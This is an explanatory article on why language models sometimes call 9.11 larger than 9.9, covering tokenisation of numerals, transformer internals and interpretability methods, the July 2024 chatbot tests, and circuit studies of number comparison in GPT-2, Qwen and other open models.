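# Why language models get simple number comparisons wrong while solving harder problems

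## How a language model answers a question about two numbers, and how researchers look inside it

Large language models are programs that continue a text one piece at a time, and the better ones solve mathematics problems that most people cannot. Yet some of these models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and a public test in July 2024 made this error widely known. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) counts such comparisons among the most basic tasks that models still fail.

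One explanation, based mainly on evidence from a small Google model called Gemma-2-2B, is that the model compares the numbers correctly internally, but the result is lost before the output. Another is that models rely on shortcuts, such as the length of a numeral. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what happens between the question and the answer, so this section follows one question, "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?", through a model.

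### Cutting the question into tokens

Before a question reaches the model, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with its entry number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model receives these numbers instead of the characters and handles each token as a single unit. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, documentation for a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the example of "tokenization", which becomes "token" and "ization". Numerals go through the same process, but developers disagree about how to cut them.

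Meta's Llama 3 keeps short runs of digits together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 100,000 of them from the tokeniser tiktoken. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.tokenizers._tiktoken*, which carries Meta's copyright notice, a pattern groups digits from the left in runs of up to three. Under that rule, "9.11" splits into "9", the point and "11", and the whole question splits into fourteen pieces. Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 instead makes every digit a separate token (*Gemma 2*, 2024). Qwen2.5 uses the tokeniser of the first Qwen models (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024), which also splits numbers into single digits (*Qwen Technical Report*, 2023). The token lists in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) match these descriptions, with "11" as one token in Llama 3 and two in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

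| Model | "9.8" | "9.11" | "1923" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 9 / . / 8 | 9 / . / 11 | 192 / 3 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 / . / 8 | 9 / . / 1 / 1 | 1 / 9 / 2 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 9 / . / 8 | 9 / . / 1 / 1 | 1 / 9 / 2 / 3 |

Language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports three-digit groups for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and single digits for PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama, so Meta changed its method with Llama 3. Among newer models, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports one digit per token for Qwen3.8 and groups of up to three for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. Outsiders have to infer how closed models split numbers. In the measurements of *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), the token count on two Claude models rose at the first digit of a long number and at every third digit after that. This fits groups of three, though the counting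 service returns only totals, not the token boundaries.

The entry numbers are labels and don't indicate size. In Llama 3's vocabulary, "10" is entry 605, "11" is entry 806 and "20" is entry 508. A model has to learn about the size of 11 from text during training.

Ni attributes the error to the split. In this account, the model compares the last tokens, "11" in 9.11 and "9" in 9.9, and picks 9.11 because 11 is larger. This is possible for Llama 3, but it can't be right as stated for Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5, which have no token "11". A wrong answer from either of those models needs a different or longer explanation.

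### What "9.11" can stand for

The tokens also don't determine what "9.11" means. The same four characters have several meanings in ordinary text, and 9.11 is less than 9.8 only when both are read as decimals.

| Reading | What "9.11" is | Order against 9.8 and 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal number | nine and eleven hundredths | smaller than both |
| Software version | release 11 in series 9 | newer than both |
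| Date | 11 September, or 9 November where the day comes first | later in the year than both |
| Chapter and verse | chapter 9, verse 11 | after both |

In version numbers, dates and verse references, the digits after the point form a separate whole number, so 11 comes after 8 and 9. Applying this rule to decimals gives the whole-number reading, in which 9.11 is larger than 9.8 because 11 is larger than 8. The word "bigger" suggests decimals, since hardly anyone asks which of two verses is bigger. But it is a weak cue, and a question about two software releases could use the same numerals.

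The decimal order and the whole-number order can differ only when the two numerals have different numbers of digits after the point. Since 9.34 is larger than 9.12 in both orders, a test made up of such equal-length pairs cannot show which order a model follows. The pair 9.8 and 9.11 cannot distinguish the whole-number order from a cruder shortcut, the length heuristic, which treats the numeral with more digits as larger, because both give 9.11. A pair like 9.8 and 9.05 can distinguish them, because the whole-number order gives the right answer, since 8 is larger than 5, and the length heuristic gives the wrong one.

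### From tokens to an answer

Each token enters the model as a long list of numbers. This list is the start of the residual stream, which the model maintains at every token position and which every later step reads and adds to. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the Gemma 2 models, keeps 2,304 numbers per position and passes them through 26 layers, its successive processing steps. A layer has two halves: a set of attention heads, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at one position as

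$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the halves add. Since layers only add, a late layer that cancels an earlier result does so by adding something that points the other way.

Attention heads copy information from one position to another. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, forms a weighted sum of the stream's contents at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the stream. The weights depend on the content, so a head at the end of the question may draw almost entirely on the tokens of the two numerals. Because heads cannot draw on later positions, information in "9.8 or 9.11" can move from 9.8 to 9.11 but not back. Only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching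 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model may compare the two numbers earlier, at the second numeral, but the result has to reach the last position to affect the next token.

To order 9.8 and 9.11 as decimals, a model has to compare the digits in the tenths place, the 8 of 9.8 and the first 1 of 9.11. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 split numbers into single digits, so each of these digits is the token right after the decimal point. In Llama 3, "11" is a single token, so the model needs to have learned that "11" after a decimal point begins with one tenth. Single-digit tokens therefore seem to make this question easier, though they don't guarantee a right answer.

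An MLP works at one position at a time, on whatever the heads have brought there. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the stream by its own fixed weights, passes the total through a simple curve, and writes a fixed direction back into the stream, scaled by the outcome. In the notation of Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, the whole block is

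$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

with $W_{\text{in}}$ holding the patterns to which the neurons respond, $g$ the curve, and $W_{\text{out}}$ the directions they write. A neuron could respond, for example, when the stream marks the first number as the larger one, and write a direction that raises the score of "Yes".

After the last layer comes the readout. It rescales the stream at the last position to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

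$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)$$

Here LN is the rescaling and $L$ is the number of layers. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Before this step, Gemma 2 squeezes each logit $z$ into the range from −30 to 30 by computing $30\tanh(z/30)$, which narrows the gaps between logits but keeps their order. The surrounding program then chooses either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

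If a model answers "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?" with just the number, its first two tokens are "9" and the decimal point in either case. The third token, which is "8" for 9.8 and "11" or "1" for 9.11, commits it to an answer.

### Testing what happens inside

Most of the tools below require access to a model's internal numbers, which the makers of the largest commercial models don't publish. Most of the internal evidence on number comparison comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it may not apply to much larger models.

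Forced choice is the simplest method and uses only the model's output. Bhardia and colleagues use prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compare only the logits of "Yes" and "No". The word with the higher logit counts as the answer, even if the model would have written something else when generating freely. This moves the decision to the first token and makes scoring trivial. However, one word can get a higher logit for reasons unrelated to the numbers. A model with a Yes-bias, a tendency to answer Yes whatever the numbers are, may get every true statement right and every false one wrong, scoring 50% on a balanced test. Asking about each pair in both orders reveals this bias.

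The logit lens applies the final readout to an earlier layer, computing $W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell)$ for some $\ell < L$. Suppose a model with 26 layers receives "Is 9.8 > 9.11? Answer:", for which the right answer is Yes. If the logit for "Yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "No" after layer 20, but 1 lower at the end, the answer changed somewhere in the last six layers. Researchers can conclude much less from a meaningless result at an early layer, because the readout fits the format of the last layer, and an earlier layer may hold the same information in a form that the readout doesn't pick up.

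Linear probes avoid this problem because researchers train a separate one for each layer. They might run a model on a thousand numerals, save the residual stream at the last digit of each, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is close to the number's value. If the probe then returns about 9.8 for a 9.8 that wasn't in its training data, and about 9.1 for 9.11, the values are present at that layer. The model may still not use them. Subtracting one probe output from the other gives the correct comparison, but the researcher does that subtraction. A probe trained on the comparison itself ("first larger" or "second larger") is a more direct test, though it can also rely on something that merely correlates with the label, such as the length of the numerals. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* cautions that the layer where a pattern is easiest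 to read need not be the layer that most affects the model's answer.

To show that part of a model affects its output, researchers have to intervene on that part. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard method, in which researchers overwrite some internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, and observe what happens to the output. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two sentences. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the model gets the Colosseum sentence again, but with the internal state at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that state held enough information from the Eiffel Tower sentence to change the prediction.

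For numbers, researchers can swap the two numerals. "Is 1987 > 1923?" gives Yes and "Is 1923 > 1987?" gives No, with the same digits in both prompts. Bhardia and colleagues call these the clean and the corrupt prompt, patch from the clean run into the corrupt one, and score the effect on a token's logit $z$ as

$$\frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{corrupt}}}{z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

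If the logit of "Yes" is 12 in the clean run, 8 in the corrupt run and 11 after the patch, the score is 0.75, which means the patched part restores three quarters of the difference. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the information may be elsewhere or several parts may carry it at once. In a variant, researchers take the replacement from another layer of the same run. For example, copying the stream from layer 20 into the last layer shows what the model would answer if it skipped the layers in between.

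Ablation removes a part's contribution, in the simplest case by setting chosen neurons or heads to zero. If the part rarely takes the value zero in normal use, some of the damage comes from giving later layers unusual input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists alternatives that substitute an average, random values or values from another input. Suppose a model wrongly answers "No" to "Is 9.8 > 9.11?", and zeroing ten late neurons changes the answer to "Yes". Those neurons contributed to the error, but they may have nothing to do with decimals. If they make "No" more likely whatever the numbers are, removing them will fix this answer and spoil others that were right. Researchers therefore also need to test the same ablation on the reversed question and on pairs the model got right.

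## The 9.11 and 9.9 question of July 2024

On 13 July 2024, the Chinese talent show *Singer* aired an episode in which the pop star Sun Nan received 13.8% of the audience vote and the American singer Chanté Moore 13.11%. Sun finished third, just ahead of Moore, and some viewers protested because they thought 13.11% was the larger share. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans* reports that related hashtags had hundreds of millions of views by the following Thursday. In one online poll, 8% of 5,191 people picked 13.11 as the higher number. Viewers also asked chatbots, which gave conflicting answers.

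Around the same time, Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, and Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, posted on X about leading models failing at basic maths. The South China Morning Post's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. The Chinese news outlet Yicai put the question to twelve chatbots, and eight chose 9.11. *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present* (Zhang, 2024) gives the same count, and Sixth Tone names three of the eight.

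The table compares Yicai's results with those in Chen's South China Morning Post report and Volkov's web article about the episode, *Large Language Models Fail Basic Math*. The results describe the chatbots as they were in July 2024.

| Chatbot | Yicai | Chen | Volkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | – | wrong | wrong |
| Mistral AI | – | wrong | – |
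| Gemini Advanced (Google) | – | – | wrong |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | wrong | wrong at first | wrong |
| Baixiaoying (Baichuan) | – | wrong at first | – |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu) | – | – | wrong |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | wrong | right | right |
| Ernie (Baidu) | right | right | right at first, then wrong |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | right | right, by running Python code | – |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | right | – | right |
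| MiniMax | right | – | – |

The columns differ on Doubao and Ernie. That's unsurprising if each entry rests on a single conversation, since chatbots usually pick their tokens partly at random and the testers didn't all use the same wording. A right answer doesn't always mean the model compared the numbers itself, as in Chen's test, where Qwen used a Python program.

The episode drew attention because the same models were getting good at hard mathematics. Goodside wrote that developers had made bad maths so rare that the remaining errors were "newly shocking to users". On 25 July the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the question as his first example of "jagged intelligence", his term for the mix of impressive results and silly mistakes. *Phrase*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, preserves his post.

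### How the wording changed the answer

Goodside soon found that the error depended on how he asked. In Volkov's second-hand account, the models got it wrong only when the numbers came before the question, as in "9.11 and 9.9, which is bigger?", and got it right when the question came first. Changing the punctuation or swapping words made no difference as long as the numbers came first.

This has a plausible mechanical explanation. Attention heads can only draw on earlier positions, so when the numbers come first, the model processes them before it has any information about what the user wants. When "which is bigger" comes first, that information is available at both numerals. Nobody in July 2024 tested this explanation inside a model, though, and putting the question first seems to make a correct answer more likely without guaranteeing it. Karpathy's version put the question first and still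 got a wrong answer. The presentation of *Number Cookbook*, a benchmark of basic number skills by Yang, Hu and colleagues, also shows GPT-4o answering "9.11 > 9.9" to a question-first prompt.

Other changes of wording had mixed effects. Volkov reports that restricting the question to "real numbers" didn't help, but that calling 9.11 a double-precision floating-point number (a standard computer format for decimals) did. Asking the model for steps also worked, while giving it a role to play had little effect. TechNode reports that ChatGPT and Kimi, both wrong at first, answered correctly once users added "in terms of numerical value". In Chen's account, Kimi and Baixiaoying also corrected themselves after a user led them through the problem step by step.

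These recoveries are weaker evidence than they look, because the question has only two likely answers and a user who adds a clarification hints that the last answer was wrong. Sixth Tone reports that most models in Yicai's test gave the right answer once reporters challenged them. To show that a phrase helps, someone would have to test it many times in the opening message of a new conversation, and also check that follow-up questions don't turn right answers into wrong ones.

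Models sometimes failed even when they wrote out their steps. Volkov describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly expanding 9.11 as 9 + 1/10 + 1/100 and 9.9 as 9 + 9/10, then concluding that 9.11 is larger than 9.90 by 0.01. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, includes a case study in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared 9.11 and 9.8, reasoned in writing that "11 is greater than 8", and gave the wrong answer.

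Adding a zero seems to have helped more. When Sixth Tone's reporters asked ChatGPT about 13.11 and 13.8, its answers looked random, but it did better with 13.80. Either shortcut would fit this result. With two digits after each point, a model that treats those digits as whole numbers compares 80 with 11 and gets the right answer, and a model that picks the longer numeral is no longer misled, because both are the same length. A right answer on 13.80 therefore doesn't show that the model compares the numbers as decimals. Chen's headline used 9.90, and Doubao's correct answer compared US$9.90 with US$9.11. If the user typed 9.90, that could explain why Doubao was right there but failed Yicai's test.

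### Does token splitting explain it?

The explanation that spread fastest, which Ni also gives, was that the model compares the token "11" with the token "9". Volkov supports it with OpenAI's public tokeniser, in which "9" is entry 24 and "11" is entry 994. Those entry numbers are only labels, but the way the tokeniser splits "9.11" could matter, because the model receives "11" as a single unit.

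The split is not the whole cause, because models with single-digit tokens also fail. Gemma-2-2B gets comparisons of this kind wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote that 11 is greater than 8, although it had received the 11 as two separate 1s. Written reasoning may not match the computation that produces an answer, but here it shows that a model can rejoin the digits and then misread them as a whole number. Mistral is a probable third case. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* found that an open Mistral model also splits numbers digit by digit, and a Mistral chatbot was among those that answered 9.11 in 2024, though it may have used a different tokeniser.

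The wording effects also count against the tokenization explanation. "9.11" contains the same three tokens whether or not the user mentions floating-point numbers, yet GPT-4o's answer could change. So merging "11" into one token is neither necessary nor sufficient for the error.

A merged "11" may still make the mistake more likely. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 and found some evidence that tokenisers matter. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 90% accuracy or better on decimal comparison up to much longer numerals than the other two, which Ni attributes to differences in how the models split numbers. But the models also differ in size, training data and much else. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, changing only the tokeniser, and compare the error rates.

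### Do software versions explain it?

The rival explanation is that a model might have learned from its training text that "9.11" usually follows "9.9", and might fall back on that order when nothing in the question rules it out. The training text contains lists of software versions, book sections and verses in that order. *9.9 vs 9.11* (Liang, 2025) gives iOS releases and game patches as examples. It also lists the Dewey library system, but this is a mistake, because Dewey numbers are decimals and libraries shelve 595.11 before 595.9.

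This explanation fits the wording effects better than token splitting does. Phrases such as "double-precision" and "numerical value" suggest a number rather than a version, and both seemed to help. There is also evidence from other tasks that models mix up different readings of the same digits. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) looks at numerals such as 911, which can be a quantity or a string of characters. It reports that when six models were asked how similar pairs of numbers were, their answers blended the two readings. Stating whether the numerals were numbers or strings reduced the blending but didn't remove it.

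Still, context dependence doesn't prove the version explanation. A phrase like "double-precision" may make the model more careful or lead it to draw on text in which people compare decimals correctly, regardless of what caused the original error. "Real numbers" should have ruled out versions just as well, but it didn't correct the answer. People also make the same mistake when versions aren't involved, as the 8% in the Chinese poll did when arguing about vote shares such as 13.11%. Some people misread decimals, and a model trained on their writing could learn the mistake directly.

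Another possible explanation is that models treat the number with more digits as larger, which would also lead them to choose 9.11 over 9.9. A pair such as 9.8 and 9.05 would separate this from the version-number explanation, because 9.05 has more digits but 9.8 would be the later version. None of the press tests of July 2024 included such a pair. Testing the version-number explanation properly also requires evidence from inside a model, such as the work on neurons for dates and Bible verses in Llama-3.1-8B.

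By 2025, models could make the opposite mistake and treat version numbers as decimals. When Liang asked "which version is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11", Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9 and explained it as a decimal comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11, but its explanation also treated the versions as decimals. Liang thinks developers had fixed the maths question by pushing models towards decimals. That's a guess about training, but the results show that including the word "version" doesn't always stop a model from treating the numbers as decimals.

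### When 9.11 is simply wrong

The plain question is slightly ambiguous, but someone who asks which of two bare numbers is bigger almost certainly means decimals. A good answer can give the decimal result and mention the other reading, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did for 9.8 and 9.11 in *「9.8は9.11より小さい」は正しいですか?*, a small poll of models by the AI vendor Opper. Asking the user which reading they meant is also defensible.

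Many of the recorded answers can't be explained as comparisons of software versions, because their wording treats 9.11 and 9.9 as decimals. In *Issue with Number Comparison in ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes the reply "Mathematically, 9.11 is greater than 9.9." In another thread, *GPt 4o mini is dummber than you can think*, GPT-4o mini's answer describes 9.11 as "numerically higher".

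Models also made errors with decimals like these in arithmetic, where the question is even less ambiguous, and the errors lasted into the GPT-5 generation. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a forum user gave each of several OpenAI models the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11 fifty times. The answer is 0.79. The chat model, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, got it right 4 times. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got it right 47 times, and two smaller GPT-5 models were right every time. The same user found that the chat model's success rate rose from roughly 10% to as much as 45% when the prompt was on one line instead of three. Another user reported that the chat model got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right.

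These counts are informal, and they show a weakness in one GPT-5 model, not all of them. But United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports the same error in Microsoft 365, where GPT-5 in "Work" mode gave x = −0.21 instead of 0.79 for the equation 10.9 = x + 10.11.

The model may have reached that wrong number by treating 10.11 as larger and subtracting 10.90 from it column by column. The hundredths give 1, and the tenths, after borrowing a unit, give 11 − 9 = 2. If the model then fails to deduct the borrowed unit, it gets 0.21, and the wrong order explains the minus sign. Claude 3 Haiku made what looks like the same mistake in Opper's *Which number is larger?*, where it answered that 9.11 exceeds 9.9 by 0.21. This explanation is reconstructed from the outputs, but if it is right, a wrong comparison can carry over into a calculation unrelated to version numbers.

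### The record since 2024

The original error faded unevenly. On 20 August, one user in the forum thread *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible* reported that GPT-4o now answered correctly, while others still got 9.11. By July 2025, every model in Liang's test got the plain question right, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A month later, *Which one is larger?* (2025) reported much worse results with 3.11 and 3.9, chosen in case models had memorised 9.11 and 9.9. Only three of ten model settings passed. Gemma-3-27B, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-5 without its thinking mode all failed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b failed at low and medium reasoning effort and passed at high. A small DeepSeek model gave the wrong answer after writing 5,788 tokens over twelve minutes.

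Part of that drop may come from the choice of numbers. Python 3.9 and 3.11 are real, widely used releases, so the new pair is much easier to read as version numbers than 9.9 and 9.11 are. GPT-5 in thinking mode gave both readings and asked which one the user meant, and the blogger then decided that the question was badly designed. Each setting also had only one recorded run, and most of the local models ran in compressed form, which can reduce accuracy.

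Opper's *Which number is larger?* is the broadest recent record. It is undated, but the models it includes place it in 2026. Of 48 votes, 41 were for 9.9, including those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The seven wrong votes came mostly from older or smaller models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 Nano, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, GLM 4.7 Flash and one of two entries labelled Mistral Small.

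Opper's summary attributes the wrong votes to treating the decimal places as whole numbers, but the models' explanations vary more than that. GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanation fits the summary, since it wrote that 11 is greater than 9. Llama 3.3 70B compared only the hundredths place, where 9.11 has a 1 and 9.9 has a 0. GLM 4.7 Flash correctly lined up 9.110 and 9.900, then wrote that both had a 1 in the tenths place. Mistral Small wrote that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 but voted for 9.11 anyway. All of these errors could still share one cause, with the explanations made up to fit the votes, but the text alone isn't enough to tell.

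The newest models with recorded answers are GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. All four correctly answered No in Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, another undated poll, apparently from mid-2026. Each model answered only once, and people had discussed the puzzle online for two years, so the poll is little evidence of how these models handle unfamiliar decimals. Claude Fable 5 even described the version-number trap in its reply. Ni's benchmark covers decimal comparison more systematically, but there seems to be no published test that asks the current leading models the plain question repeatedly, with new pairs of numbers in both orders.

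## How models compare whole numbers when they get it right

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that chose 9.11 over 9.8 because "11 is greater than 8", makes no mistakes when it compares two-digit whole numbers. Researchers can work out the internal steps of a comparison from its right answers, though its wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. The most detailed work of this kind covers whole numbers of equal length, in open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

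### GPT-2 and the dates of wars

In an early study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model with very limited mathematical ability. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next token completes the end year and so should be above 32. Across 10,000 such sentences, the model assigned valid endings a total probability that was, on average, 81.7 percentage points higher than that of invalid ones.

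They then looked for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to do the task. They used path patching, which replaces what a component sends along one route and leaves its other routes unchanged. The replacement values came from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. With these values, a component that normally raises the scores of years after 32 instead raises those of years after 01, and the model makes more errors.

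In this circuit, attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the start year to the last position, and the MLPs of the last four layers raise the scores of later years. When the real start year reached the model only through this circuit, the model kept 89.5% of its performance. When the circuit received 01 and the rest of the model received the real year, the invalid endings became more probable than the valid ones.

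Several neurons make the comparison together. In the layer 10 MLP, each important neuron makes some years more likely and others less likely, and the combined effect of the top ten, out of 3,072, is a rough version of "greater than". *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) analyzed the same MLP with a different method and traced its input to head 1 of layer 9, which is also in the original circuit.

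GPT-2 also uses this circuit when it shouldn't. If the prompt gives 1732 as the year a war ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, the model still assigns more probability to years after 1732. Hanna and colleagues couldn't determine whether the MLPs represent size in general or look up memorised lists of later years. The internal states for different years were arranged in order, but removing the dimensions that showed this order barely changed the output.

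In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues found better evidence that such an order matters. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and fitted a direction in the residual stream that tracks birth years. Shifting the model's representation of the second person along this direction flipped the answer more often than shifting it in a random direction. This shows that the direction affects the comparison, but it doesn't show how the model compares the two years.

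### How Qwen compares 99 and 61

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) worked out that missing part for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. Their prompt gives one solved example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", followed by an unfinished sentence of the same form. The model completed it correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

The experiment to map the internal states used 1,000 random pairs of numbers, each in both orders, for a total of 2,000 ordered pairs. The two numbers in a pair always had different first digits, and Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, so the first digit of its answer shows which number it chose.

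Hindupur and colleagues tested the role of each component with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, on 400 further examples. In one example, the model processes 12 and 61, and the researchers overwrite part of its internal state with the state from a run on 99 and 61. The model then writes 12, though it should write 99 if the overwritten part carried the answer itself. The patch makes the model treat the first number as the larger one, so it writes whatever number stands first in its own prompt. The researchers therefore count an intervention as successful when the model names the smaller number in that prompt.

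Some of the failed interventions also fit this account. In one, the prompt contained 55 and 33, and the researchers replaced the whole state at the last digit of 33 with the state from a run on 55 and 70. The model answered 30, with the 3 from 33 and the 0 from 70. It seems to have selected the position of the second number and copied the digits from there one by one, including the 0 introduced by the patch.

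To compare 99 and 61, the model first represents the size of each number. By layer 13 of 28, the residual stream at the last digit of 99 encodes the size of 99 along a direction $u$, and the stream at the last digit of 61 encodes the size of 61 along another direction, $v_2$. The value along $u$ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 40 and 80.

In layer 14, attention head 14 copies the size of 99 to the position of 61. It draws on the position of the first number whatever that number is, and writes the size along a new direction, $v_1$. The residual stream at 61 then contains the sum

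$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

where $y_1$ is 99, $y_2$ is 61, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a distance along its direction. The two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08. This keeps the numbers apart. If both sizes lay along the same direction and used the same scale, 99 and 61 would give the same sum as 61 and 99, and the model couldn't tell which came first.

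The sum places each pair of numbers at a point on a plane. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ were natural logarithms, 99 and 61 would lie at about (4.6, 4.1), and 12 and 61 at about (2.5, 4.1). A straight line separates the pairs whose first number is larger from those whose second number is larger. The researchers could change the model's answer predictably by moving its state around this plane.

The MLP neurons draw that line over two layers. In layer 14, each important neuron responds only in a limited region of the plane. Some compare the two numbers within that region, while others only mark that the numbers fall in a certain range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a comparison that works across the whole range of two-digit numbers. They respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively when the first is, so they are negative for 99 and 61. Together they write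 to a single direction that encodes whether the larger number comes first or second. Twelve of the 37,888 neurons in these two layers, six in each, perform much of this computation.

The table gives the success rates of the interventions, judged by the first digit of the answer. The runs differed in either the first or the second number.

| What the researchers patched | First number differs | Second number differs |
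|---|---|---|
| Size of the first number at its own position ($u$) | 94% | – |
| Size of the first number in the output of head 14 ($v_1$) | 46% | 0% |
| Size of the second number at its own position ($v_2$) | 0% | 79% |
| Plane containing both sizes, layer 14 | 81% | 95% |
| Direction for the position of the larger number, layer 15 | 100% | 66% |

The account predicts the zeros, because a direction that carries only one number's size shouldn't matter when the other number changes. The 46% for head 14 is partly due to where the researchers applied the patch, since patching $v_1$ in the residual stream just before the MLP raised the figure to 71%.

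It is harder to explain why patching $u$ alone succeeded in 94% of tests when replacing the entire layer 13 state at the same position, which includes $u$, succeeded in only 7%. The researchers found $u$ by training a direction to change the model's answers, and such training can find a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. That concern doesn't apply to $v_2$, which is the direction along which the states at the second number vary most, or to the copying head and the twelve neurons, which are components of the model itself. The interventions show that these components are enough to change the answer, but they don't show that the model needs them, because other routes might take over if they were missing.

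Qwen's states for different numbers lie on a curve, which the model could have used to compare them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar curves to judge how close a line of text is to its maximum width. Qwen may use its curve for other tasks, but moving the states along straight directions was enough to change its answer when comparing numbers.

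With three numbers, Qwen tracks the largest so far. For 61, 99 and 75, it marks 99 as the largest so far, then marks 75 as not the largest. At the last position, a head in layer 20 uses the position of the largest number. The evidence here is weaker, because many patches changed the logits without changing the answer. Hindupur and colleagues also do not establish how the model turns the chosen position into an answer.

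### Other models

Bhardia and colleagues looked for the same kind of circuit in six models, using the Yes-or-No question described earlier and 1,000 random pairs of four-digit numbers. All six models scored above 98%. The researchers then patched each attention head at the last position to measure how much of the difference between a Yes run and a No run that head restored.

| Model | Accuracy | Strongest head | Share restored | Share restored by the next head |
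|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | layer 17, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | layer 24, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | layer 22, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | layer 18, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.1% | layer 15, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | layer 25, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In all four Qwen models, one or two heads in a middle or late layer write a signal that separates "Yes" from "No", and later layers pass it on to the output. In Qwen2.5-3B, the path then divides, with head 5 of layer 24 feeding a neuron that raises the score of "Yes" and head 7 feeding one that raises the score of "No". Artificially adding the signal shifted the model's preference between the two words roughly in proportion to the signal's strength, and often flipped the answer.

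The signal is visible by layer 13 in Llama, two layers before the strongest head, and partly visible by layer 18 in Gemma, seven layers before its strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the heads in these models amplify an existing comparison, and that the work is spread over many components.

Their scores support this better for Gemma than for Llama. Gemma's top heads have nearly equal scores, but Llama's strongest head stands out more from the next one than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The early appearance of Llama's signal is better evidence that Llama differs.

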